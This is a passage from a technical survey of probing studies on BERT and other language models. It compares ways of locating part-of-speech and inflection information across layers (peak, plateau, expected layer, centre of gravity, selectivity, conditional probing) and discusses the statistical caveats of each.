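A researcher who probes for part of speech also has to choose a tag set, and finer tags depend more on context. For example, Liu and colleagues also probed for CCG supertags on the text of the Penn Treebank. A supertag describes which phrases a word combines with and on which side, so a verb that takes an object has a different supertag from one that doesn't.

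BERT-base's accuracy on supertags rose from 71.5% at layer 0 to a peak of 93.7% at layer 8. Accuracy on ordinary part-of-speech tags for the same text rose by 7 points, compared with 22 for supertags, and peaked two layers earlier. The supertag curve is also flat around its peak, so the larger gain is a firmer finding than the later peak.

*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) studied the effect of the annotation scheme directly, but for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the giver and Mary is the recipient. The study probed multilingual BERT on the same sentences labeled with roles from three schemes. The English data had 5 roles in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet.

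Their probe took one vector for the verb and one for the participant, and learned separate layer weights for each. The participant's weights differed little between annotation schemes. For the verb, the English PropBank probe relied on the layers also useful for grammatical relations, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers, where the identity of the word is easy to read. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with similar behaviour or meaning, so it helps to know which verb it is.

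In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the other two. The German PropBank labels derive from a corpus with FrameNet annotation and, unlike the English labels, are consistent within each group of verbs. Kuznetsov and Gurevych think this led the probe to rely on information about verb groups. If they are right, two datasets can produce different layer weights even if their annotation schemes have the same name.

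The study gives only indirect evidence about part of speech, which was a reference task with one tag set per language. The probes tagged 97% of words correctly in both English and German. Still, the results are a reason to compare part-of-speech profiles only when the tag sets match.

### Newer and larger models

*Model Internal Sleuthing*, published in its final form in July 2026, extends this kind of measurement to 25 models and six languages. Its two labels are lexeme and inflection, not part of speech. The lexeme is the dictionary word, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked", and inflection is a feature such as past tense or plural.

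Inflection is still closely related to part of speech. The English data contains only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a past-tense form must be a verb and a comparative must be an adjective. A probe that identifies the inflection therefore usually also identifies the part of speech.

The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on English, in percent, at five depths from the lowest layer to the last.

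| Label and model | Lowest | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, BERT-base | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Inflection, BERT-large | 93.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
| Inflection, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Lexeme, BERT-base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Lexeme, BERT-large | 89.6 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| Lexeme, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

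In BERT, accuracy for inflection rises slightly and then falls across the layers, as it does for part of speech. In the newer models, inflection accuracy stays between 90% and 100% at nearly every layer. Turkish is the main exception, at 85% to 92%. Its words can carry long chains of endings, which makes the task harder.

The lexeme becomes harder to read in the deeper layers of every model. Accuracy falls from 91% to 31% in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a later relative of BERT, but by only about 12 points in Llama. Training seems to contribute to this decline. *Model Internal Sleuthing* follows two models through training, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and in both the lexeme was easier to read early in training than later.

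This fading can move the peak for inflection if probes are scored by selectivity instead of accuracy. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task, in which every word has an arbitrary label that the probe can only learn by recognising the word. In BERT-base, the selectivity for inflection rises throughout the layers, from 35 points at the lowest to 61 at the last. Accuracy on the real labels hardly changes, but accuracy on the arbitrary labels drops from about 59% to 34%. The last layer therefore has the highest selectivity mainly because the probe is worse at recognising individual words there.

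### Why the score falls in the last layers

The usual explanation for the drop in the last layers is that they serve BERT's training task. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the more of a fixed-size vector a layer uses for predicting words, the less room remains for information useful for other tasks.

They tested this on ELMo, whose training code was available. For each layer, they trained a new classifier to predict the next and previous words from that layer's vectors, and compared the results with the probing scores. Layers that were better for predicting words tended to be worse for the probing tasks. This supports a trade-off in ELMo, but it is a correlation over a handful of layers, and they did not repeat the test on BERT.

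De Vries and colleagues suggest that BERT's last layers may discard general categories in favour of whatever identifies the exact word piece, because the output for a visible word should be roughly the word itself. BERT's training encourages this, since a few of the words it has to predict stay unchanged in the text. The decline for adjectives and adverbs would also fit this explanation if their meaning matters more than their class for choosing the word.

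If this account were right, word identity should become easier to read again near the top. But in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, lexeme scores are lowest at BERT's last layer. This doesn't refute the account, because a linear probe has trouble with thousands of lexemes, and the decline was milder with a probe that has a hidden layer. BERT also passes its last-layer vectors through one more small network before it predicts a word. Still, the idea that BERT's top layers return to representing the input now looks too simple.

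ELECTRA provides a partial test because its last layers do not have to reproduce words. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that detecting swapped words requires more information about context, which would explain why ELECTRA's high scores are in deeper layers than BERT's. However, ELECTRA's scores also decline towards the last layer, and XLNet's high scores are in earlier layers than BERT's even though both models predict words. The training task probably matters, but it cannot account for all of these differences.

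It also doesn't explain why BERT-large's score falls almost five times as far as BERT-base's on the Penn Treebank, when both models have the same training task. For inflection, their scores fall by nearly the same amount, 2.6 and 2.9 points. The studies use different probes as well as different labels. Liu and colleagues trained their probes step by step with the same settings at every layer, while *Model Internal Sleuthing* calculates the best weights for its linear probe directly. Some of BERT-large's steep drop could therefore come from probes that trained poorly on its last layers. Retraining those probes with several learning rates would test this and take little compute.

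## Reading a location off the curve

A layer profile of BERT-base has 13 scores, and most papers that cite one reduce it to a single layer number. That number depends on the method used to choose it. On the Penn Treebank, reasonable methods put part of speech anywhere from layer 1 to layer 6.

### Peak, plateau, onset and gain

The peak layer, here layer 6, is the easiest location to find, but it depends entirely on small differences at the top of the curve and doesn't take the lower values into account.

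The plateau is the run of layers whose scores are indistinguishable from the peak score. Finding it properly requires an estimate of the error in each score. Without that estimate, one has to use a fixed margin. Layers 4 to 10 all score within half a point of layer 6, so with a half-point margin the plateau covers seven of the 13 layers.

The onset layer is the first layer whose score passes some threshold, so it depends largely on the threshold chosen. The onset is layer 2 for a threshold of 95%, layer 3 for 96% and layer 4 for 96.5%. On the harder English Web Treebank, accuracy doesn't reach 95% until layer 6. A threshold set relative to the curve's rise is safer. For example, a threshold at 90% of the gain between layer 0 and the peak puts the onset at layer 4 on both collections.

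The gain at a layer is its score minus the score of the layer below. Layer 1 adds 3.81 points and layer 2 adds 1.96, together 83% of the total gain. No later layer adds more than half a point. By this measure, the location is layers 1 and 2.

### The expected layer

Tenney and colleagues turned the gains $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ of their cumulative probes, which see every layer from 0 up to $\ell$, into a single number. This expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by the gains:

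$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If all the improvement came at layer 3, the expected layer would be 3. It would also be 3 if half the improvement came at layer 1 and half at layer 5, even though layer 3 brought no improvement.

For part of speech in BERT-large, the expected layer is about 3.4 out of 24. The sum starts at layer 1, so it leaves out the 89% of tags that the probe already gets right at layer 0. The expected layer therefore describes where the probe improves on the remaining words, not where it can tag a typical word.

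Most published profiles come from probes that see one layer at a time. The formula still works on them with one change, which is to count gains only up to the peak. For BERT-base on the Penn Treebank, this gives

$$\frac{1(3.81)+2(1.96)+3(0.32)+4(0.49)+5(0.11)+6(0.27)}{6.96} = \frac{12.82}{6.96} \approx 1.8$$

Without that change, the later losses distort the result. A cumulative probe at layer 12 can still use layer 6, so in principle its score never falls, but a single-layer probe uses only layer 12, and its score does fall. The formula multiplies each gain or loss by its layer number, so late losses count far more than early gains. The 0.31 points lost at layer 12 contribute −3.72 to the sum, which almost cancels the 3.81 points gained at layer 1. Over all 12 layers the result is 0.6, although an average of layer numbers from 1 to 12 cannot be below 1. For BERT-large, whose scores fall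 further, the result is −25.

The table applies the measures to three of the curves from the previous section.

| Measure | BERT-base, Penn Treebank | BERT-base, Web Treebank | BERT-large, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | 6 | 8 | 13 and 14 |
| Layers within 0.5 points of the peak | 4–10 | 5–9 | 7–19 |
| First layer with 95% accuracy | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| First layer with 90% of the gain | 4 | 4 | 6 |
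| First layer with half of the gain | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer with the largest gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain-weighted average layer | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The gain-weighted average is much more stable than the peak. Between the two text collections, the peak moves by two layers and the average by about 0.1. The average moves less because it depends mostly on the early gains, which are far larger than any noise. The average for BERT-large, 3.1, is close to the 3.4 that Tenney and colleagues got with cumulative probes on different text, which suggests that the adapted formula measures much the same thing as the original.

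Researchers still use the original version. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies it to grammatical structure in BERT-base and BERT-large, with five random seeds and error bars. Its probes reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which. Links inside short phrases, such as the subject's noun phrase, had a lower expected layer than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. Overall scores levelled off around the middle layers and did not drop later, as they should when probes can also use lower layers.

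De Vries and colleagues found in their Dutch experiments that adding a late layer to a cumulative probe sometimes lowered its score, probably because the probe overfitted, meaning it learned accidental features of the training data. Anyone who uses the original formula should therefore check for negative gains.

### The centre of gravity

The other measure of Tenney and colleagues uses the weights inside a probe that sees all the layers. The probe receives a weighted sum of a word's vectors,

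$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of word $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $\gamma$ is a learned scaling factor. The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to one, and the probe learns them along with everything else. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$$

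In "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline", the center of gravity of the layer weights for part of speech in BERT-large is about 11.7, while the expected layer, which is calculated from the gain in probing score at each layer, is 3.4. The two measures therefore put part of speech about halfway and a seventh of the way up the same model, using the same data. The other tasks show a similar split. For many of them, the gains are largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20.

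Tenney and colleagues explain the early gains by shallow cues, which are enough to get many examples right even if BERT resolves the hard ones much later. The weights reflect which layers are most useful to a probe that has access to all of them. The label should be easy to read from those layers, so the centre of gravity ought to fall nearer the plateau than the steep part of the curve.

However, a centre of gravity near the middle may mean very little. If the probe gave every layer of BERT-large the same weight, the centre would be exactly 12. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports weights close to that for multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The largest weight was never more than about 2.2 times the smallest. The entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, never fell below 3.62 bits, compared with 3.70 for 13 equal weights. In the 50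 tasks with the least even weights, the higher layers had more weight than the lower ones, even though the tasks concerned word forms and many researchers expect that information to be in the lower layers.

De Vries and colleagues add that a centre matches the peak of the weights only if their distribution is roughly bell-shaped. If the distribution has a long tail or two peaks, the centre can fall on a layer that the probe hardly uses.

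A layer's weight also depends on the length of its vectors, because the probe has to weight short vectors more heavily to get the same effect. An earlier study had concluded from a large weight that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 to identify which expressions refer to the same thing. Fayyaz and colleagues found that XLNet's vectors are far shorter at layer 0 than at any other layer, and they argue that the large weight may only compensate for this. The problem is smaller in BERT, whose vectors have roughly the same length at every layer. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before mixing them also reduces the problem.

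Fayyaz and colleagues avoided the weights altogether. They probed each layer separately and put its compression score $c^{(\ell)}$ in place of the weight:

$$\bar{E}_c[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, c^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} c^{(\ell)}}$$

Researchers have used a weighted centre of the layers to compare the depth of information in BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. The method doesn't work with plain accuracy, which varies too little between layers. For BERT-base on the Penn Treebank, the accuracy-weighted centre is 6.04, almost the same as the 6.00 that 13 identical scores would give.

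### How large a difference has to be

On the Web Treebank, layer 8 of BERT-base leads layer 6 by only 0.06 points. Whether that gap means anything depends partly on the size of the test set. According to Universal Dependencies, the project that publishes the grammatical annotations, the whole collection has 254,830 words. The standard test set is about a tenth of that, or roughly 25,000 words. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ words is

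$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.952 \times 0.048}{25{,}000}} \approx 0.0014$$

or 0.14 percentage points. The gap between the two layers is less than half of that, and amounts to about 15 words.

This comparison is a little too strict, because both probes tag the same words. A sentence that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so some of the error cancels. Only the words that exactly one probe gets right affect the difference. If there are $d$ such words, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d}$ words. A lead of 15 words reaches two standard errors only if $d$ is at most 56. Each probe makes about 1,200 errors, so this would require the two to fail on almost exactly the same words.

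That is unlikely. In the Dutch experiments of de Vries and colleagues, 15% of the words were misclassified by at least one of the 26 probes, so different layers fail on different words. If the probes for layers 6 and 8 disagreed on 2% of the test words, or 500, the standard error of the difference would be 22 words, which is larger than the lead.

The same arithmetic can define the plateau without an arbitrary margin, as every layer within two standard errors of layer 8. On the Web Treebank, that gives layers 6 to 8, assuming 2% disagreement between layer 8 and each other layer. Treating the scores as independent widens the plateau to layers 5 to 9. The true range is probably somewhat wider than the paired calculation suggests, because errors within a sentence tend to occur together, so 25,000 words carry less information than 25,000 independent trials. Variation between training runs adds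 further uncertainty.

With the individual predictions saved, a researcher can check how much the peak layer depends on the choice of test sentences. The researcher draws sentences at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then finds the peak layer in that sample, and repeats this a thousand times. If the peak is at layer 8 in 45% of the samples and at layer 6 in 30%, the researcher can say only that it is somewhere around layers 6 to 8. Repeating the procedure with retrained probes accounts for the variation between runs.

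### Words with an unusual tag

The gains for part of speech might come so early because most words are easy to tag. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, tested this by scoring words that carry their most frequent tag separately from words that carry a different one, such as "walk" in "The walk was long" if it is usually a verb. They expected BERT to resolve the unusual cases in deeper layers, as earlier work had suggested.

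Their main measure is the accuracy a layer adds to the layer below. To calculate it, they gave the probe the vectors of both layers side by side, written $[h_i; h_{i-1}]$, and subtracted the accuracy from the lower layer alone:

$$G_i = \mathrm{Acc}([h_i; h_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{i-1})$$

The probe keeps the lower layer's vector, so it can still use information that the new layer has dropped. Setting negative gains to zero and dividing each gain by the total then gives each layer's share of the improvement.

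They did this for seven BERT models, each trained on one language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. The probes had one hidden layer of 64 units and were trained on 1,000 sentences per language. The scores are means over ten seeds.

| Measure | English, usual tag | English, unusual tag | Mean of seven models, usual tag | Mean of seven models, unusual tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
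| Peak layer | 4 | 7 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Peak layer when the probe also sees layer 0 | 10 | 8 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Layer with the largest gain | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of the gain made at layer 1 | 31% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Share of the gain made by layer 3 | 83% | 75% | 76% | 77% |

As expected, unusual tags peaked at a later layer than usual ones in all seven models. But the largest gain for unusual tags came earlier on average than for usual ones, contrary to the expectation.

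The two results are consistent. A probe at layer 0 fails on most of the unusual tags, and many of these errors disappear at layer 1, where context first becomes available. The hardest cases keep improving for several more layers, which moves the peak to a higher layer. For words with their usual tag, the probe has little room to improve after layer 0, so small differences determine which layer shows the largest gain.

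When the probe was also given layer 0, the English peak for usual tags moved from layer 4 to layer 10. Some of the original decline after layer 4 must therefore come from losing information about the word itself, which the probe can recover from layer 0. Measuring only what context adds would give a much later peak.

The results varied a lot between languages. The peak for unusual tags ranged from layer 4 to layer 11. Layer 1 accounted for 44% of the gain for usual tags in the Finnish model, 13% in the Swedish one and none in the German one. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that such patterns are not robust across models. They could not say whether the languages caused the variation, because the models also differ in their training text and some training settings.

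Their method is also limited because it doesn't count losses and assumes that information builds up from one layer to the next. If information became hard to read at one layer and easy again at the next, the method would count its return as a new gain.

The side-by-side vectors made little difference in practice. Subtracting the accuracies of neighbouring layers instead changed the shares for part of speech by 5.6 percentage points on average, so someone with only a published table of accuracies can estimate roughly where the gains fall.

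### The order of the tasks

Tenney and colleagues' best-known finding is that part of speech comes first in BERT, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software handled these steps in the same order, one program after another, hence the "pipeline" in their title.

Tenney and colleagues did not claim that every sentence follows this order. In their example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes had settled on labelling "toronto" as the one being beaten by layer 2 or 3, but only changed its entity type from a place to an organisation (the sports team) in layers 3 to 7. The semantic role came before the entity type, the reverse of the general order.

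In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested the general order of the tasks. They numbered Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks by their place in the supposed pipeline and correlated these numbers with each measure. The correlation was very strong for the expected layer, at 0.93, but only 0.32 for the centre of gravity, which could easily be chance with eight tasks ($p = 0.44$). Support for the claimed order therefore depends heavily on which measure one uses.

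Niu and colleagues also object to the expected layer itself, because a high value can mean that the gains come late or only that they are spread out. If all 24 layers of BERT-large contributed equally, the expected layer would be 12.5, far above the 3.4 for part of speech, even though layers 12 and 13 contributed no more than any other. The data fit the second explanation well. The gains for the most semantic tasks are spread across the whole model, and the unevenness of the gains correlated with the pipeline order at −0.87, nearly as strongly as the expected layer did. For every task, the largest single gain came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came at layer 1.

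They also argue that averaging layer numbers is a statistical mistake, because the numbers only give an order and the step from layer 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 11 to 12. This objection seems less serious. The layer by which half the gain is complete depends only on the order, and for part of speech it leads to the same conclusion as the average. Spread-out gains would affect both measures.

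Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc that also shows which words it relies on. At each layer, a small network assigns a weight to every token, and GridLoc uses these weights to average the token vectors. It then combines the layers using a second set of weights, calculated separately for each sentence, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. They ran GridLoc on BERT-base for ten sentence-level tasks, such as identifying the tense of the main verb, detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, and predicting the number of words. They used 20 seeds and recorded results after each of 30 rounds of training, which gave them 600 sets of results per task.

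They sorted the tasks into surface, syntactic and semantic, and compared this ranking with the best layer in each run. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.50, but it fell to 0.13 without the two surface tasks. BERT's layers separated surface features such as sentence length from the rest, but hardly separated syntax from semantics.

The preferred layer was also unstable:

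- **Between sentences**, its standard deviation ranged from 0.6 layers for the depth of the grammatical tree to 2.4 layers for tense.
- **Between seeds**, the results could look quite different. For swapped words, the standard deviation across sentences was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another, and only one of the two runs had a cluster of sentences that favoured layer 12.
- **During training**, the layer weights in one run kept shifting until about round 15 of 30.

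Some of this instability probably comes from the method. Neighbouring layers hold much the same information, so a probe that combines them may give more weight to either with little effect on its score. The weights would then vary between seeds even if the information in BERT were stable. Training a separate probe on each layer avoids this problem.

The tokens that GridLoc relied on were far more consistent. In most sentences it gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, usually a sensible one, such as the verb or its "ed" ending for tense. The exception was tree depth, where the probe relied on prepositions mainly in low layers (average layer 3.2), verbs in the middle (5.0) and nouns higher up (7.3). Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that information about different parts of speech occupies different layers. The evidence is indirect, because the probe was predicting tree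 depth and might have used these words for other reasons.

The original claim holds up mostly for part of speech, which had the lowest value of all eight tasks on both of Tenney and colleagues' measures. When Niu and colleagues ranked each task's gains by size, the gains for part of speech also shrank most steadily with depth. Together with Kunz and Kuhlmann's results, this is good evidence that BERT makes most of its improvement on part of speech in the first few layers. The evidence that the other tasks follow in a fixed order is much weaker, especially for the semantic tasks.

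The view that language models process syntax before semantics still has wide support among researchers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls it the emerging consensus for large language models and partly confirms it by comparing the geometry of the models' vectors. This view is compatible with the criticisms, because syntax can tend to come earlier without each task having its own layer.

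### Reporting a range

Some recent papers on newer language models report more than the peak layer. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studies how models learn to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. For each profile, the paper gives the onset layer (the first with at least 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%), the peak layer, the onset as a fraction of the model's depth, and the breadth (the fraction of layers above the threshold). Reblitz-Richardson warns that the peak layer in one experiment changed with the probe's random seed, and treats that result as exploratory.

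Breadth distinguishes a narrow peak from a plateau, but a threshold of 60% would be useless for part of speech. Even layer 0 scores about 90%, so every model would have an onset at layer 0 and a breadth of 100%. With a threshold of 96.5%, BERT-base has a breadth of 54% on the Penn Treebank (7 of 13 layers).

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives a range of layers with each peak. Kazei splits the data into five parts, tests the probe on each part in turn, and lists all layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the peak's. In a model with 28 layers, the probe for whether a question concerns events after the model's training cutoff peaks at layer 13, with a range of 10 to 20. The probe for whether the model will answer an obscure question correctly peaks at layer 7, but its range is 1 to 28. That probe had only 153 questions,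 and Kazei says its peak layer is not meaningful.

Kazei also points out that the best of 29 scores tends to be a little too high. Even if a concept were equally readable at every layer, one layer would score highest by chance, and its score would overstate the true accuracy. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the peak layer using one part of the data and report that layer's score on another.

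The full list of scores is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need. When Niu and colleagues re-examined the claim about order, they had to use the ranks of the gains because Tenney and colleagues had shown the gains only as bars in a chart without numbers.

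## How the choice of probe and score changes the profile

Most layer profiles show the accuracy of a linear probe. Other probes and scores produce different curves from the same vectors, and one common score moves the peak for part of speech from the middle of BERT to its last layer. According to a well-known argument, a correct profile would have no peak.

### The information-theoretic objection

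Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the usual description of probing as a way to find out how much information a vector holds about a label. Information theory has an exact measure for this, the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag $T$ before seeing the vector $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Applied to the layers of BERT, their argument runs as follows:

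1. BERT computes each layer from the one below, and no computation can add information about a label. The vectors of a whole sentence therefore cannot hold more information about its tags at layer 6 than at layer 5.
2. Two different sentences almost never get exactly the same vectors. In principle, one could work back from any layer to the original sentence, so the layers don't lose information either.
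3. Every layer thus holds exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself, and the true profile is a flat line.
4. A probe that scores lower at some layer has only failed to extract what is there. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

The fourth step contradicts the usual preference for simple probes. The average number of bits a probe needs per label equals $H(T \mid R)$ plus a penalty for how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. This penalty is never negative, so a better probe always gives a closer estimate of $H(T \mid R)$.

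A single word's vector is an exception, since attention can add context that layer 0 lacks. If every word in every sentence gets a unique vector, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, then a single vector is enough to identify the entire sentence. That should already be true at layer 1, where attention has mixed in all the other tokens, so strictly speaking, any later rise would mean only that the information became easier to extract. But context that no probe could find is effectively absent, so it still makes sense to say that information moves to a word over several layers.

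Their own experiment shows how far real probes are from this ideal. Using multilingual BERT and eleven languages, they trained 50 multi-layer probes for each estimate and kept the best. For English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. FastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39 bits, and BERT vectors reduced it to 0.23. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, although in theory it can never do worse, because its vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to limited training data, which means that even these powerful probes measured how easy the information was to extract.

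The standard reply is that ease of extraction is what people want to know. Alain and Bengio's photograph and its raw bytes illustrate this, and Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make the same point with an encrypted document. They replace mutual information with a measure of usable information, which depends on a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes:

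$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right]$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct tag, and the formula uses the best probe in the family. Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the probe is given the vector. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from layer to layer, because a layer can put a label into a form that a linear probe can use.

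Pimentel and colleagues also recommend that future work define ease of extraction more carefully, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. The objection rules out saying that BERT "creates" part-of-speech information at layer 6, and it means that a profile always describes what a particular kind of probe can extract from each layer.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe can only separate classes with flat boundaries, while a non-linear probe, which has a hidden layer, can also use curved ones. If the non-linear probe scores much higher at some layer, the label may be present there in a form that the linear probe cannot detect. If both probes' scores fall in the upper layers, the label has become harder for both to read.

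Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared simple and more complex probes on the two-layer version of ELMo. For part of speech at layer 1, a linear probe was right for 97.2% of words and a probe with one hidden layer for 97.3%. For finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the simplest probe scored 89.0%, a probe with one hidden layer 92.3%, and a probe with two 93.9%. The simplest probe is therefore enough for part of speech, but apparently not for relations between words.

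A more powerful probe also tends to flatten the profile. Layer 1 of ELMo leads layer 2 by 0.6 points with linear probes, but by 0.3 points with probes that have a hidden layer. This fits the information-theoretic argument that a perfect probe would score the same at both layers.

Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear and ten non-linear probes and compared their errors. The non-linear probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives, as with "rental" in "rental equipment", but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combine two separate cues, one for names and one for the final "s", into a category that the model may not represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the non-linear probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe is more likely to mislead. Both points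 are reasonable, but they matter little for a part-of-speech profile, because the two probes differ so little on that task.

### Random labels for words

A probe may also reach high accuracy by memorising words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks, in which the labels are random but consistent. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one: give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabel the text with these tags. If "walk" gets the tag for prepositions, it is labelled a preposition in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags in proportion to how often the real ones occur, so that the control task and the real task have the same mix of labels.

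The probe has to memorise each word's random tag, so it can only guess for words missing from its training data. At layer 1 of ELMo, the linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity (real minus random accuracy) of 26.0 points. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.8% on them, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but the probe with the hidden layer was far better at memorising.

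Selectivity can also reverse the order of the layers:

| Linear probe on ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2, but layer 2 has clearly higher selectivity, only because it scores six points lower on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read there, not because it represents part of speech better.

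The effect in BERT is much larger. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, trained linear probes on five layers of BERT-base with the same two tasks:

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 74 | 9 |
| 1 | 89 | 73 | 16 |
| 4 | 90 | 69 | 21 |
| 8 | **91** | 60 | 31 |
| 12 | 88 | 53 | **35** |

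Accuracy peaks at layer 8, but selectivity keeps rising up to layer 12. Between those two layers the probe loses three points on the real tags and seven on the random ones, so selectivity goes up even though both scores go down. The same thing happened with inflection in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. (The accuracies here are five to eight points lower than those of Liu and colleagues on the same treebank. The difference may come from how the two studies handle split words, so it is safer to compare layers within the table than across studies.)

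Selectivity doesn't establish that part of speech "sits in" layer 12, because a layer could raise its selectivity by erasing the identity of words without representing part of speech any better. Pimentel and colleagues raise a related objection, asking why a probe should be penalised for memorising when knowing a language involves memorising its words. They also point out that the random task, unlike real language, contains no ambiguity. In that task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so a lookup table is the best possible solution.

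*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its method, which prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Judged by that gap, its selectivity, it would be the worst of the methods compared, although other tests in the same paper indicated the opposite. Success on random tags requires a vector that identifies the word and a probe that memorizes the word's tag. Selectivity measures both together, but only the second is a property of the probe.

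A similar problem affects *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which reports a "linear separability gap", the selectivity of a non-linear probe minus that of a linear one. The gap was negative on average for both inflection and lexeme, and the paper concludes that the extra capacity mostly picks up spurious patterns. For inflection, though, a linear probe's accuracy is already close to 100%. A more powerful probe can barely improve on the real labels but can improve a lot on the random ones, so a negative gap is nearly guaranteed.

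Control tasks are most useful for choosing between probes at a single layer. For a layer profile, plotting accuracy on the linguistic task and the control task as separate curves is better than publishing only the difference between them.

The idea also applies to shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Vectors from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position to test whether the probe can also distinguish vectors that work from those that don't at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control,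 by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

### Giving every probe the word itself

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, deals with word identity more directly. They train one probe on the layer-0 vector $B$ joined to the vector from a higher layer $R$, and another on $B$ joined to zeros. The score is the difference:

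$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

Both probes are given the word they are tagging, so the comparison measures only what the higher layer adds and doesn't penalise it for losing information about the word's identity. The usual comparison, which subtracts layer 0's score from the higher layer's, does penalise that loss. In an extreme case, a layer that represented only the unusual tags would score below layer 0, because unusual tags are rare, even though it encoded the correct tag in every difficult case.

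For coarse part-of-speech tags in ELMo, the usual comparison shows a gain over layer 0 of 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 bits for layer 2. With conditional probing, the gains are 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the difference between layers 1 and 2 falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. For finer tags, it falls from 0.04 to 0.01 bits.

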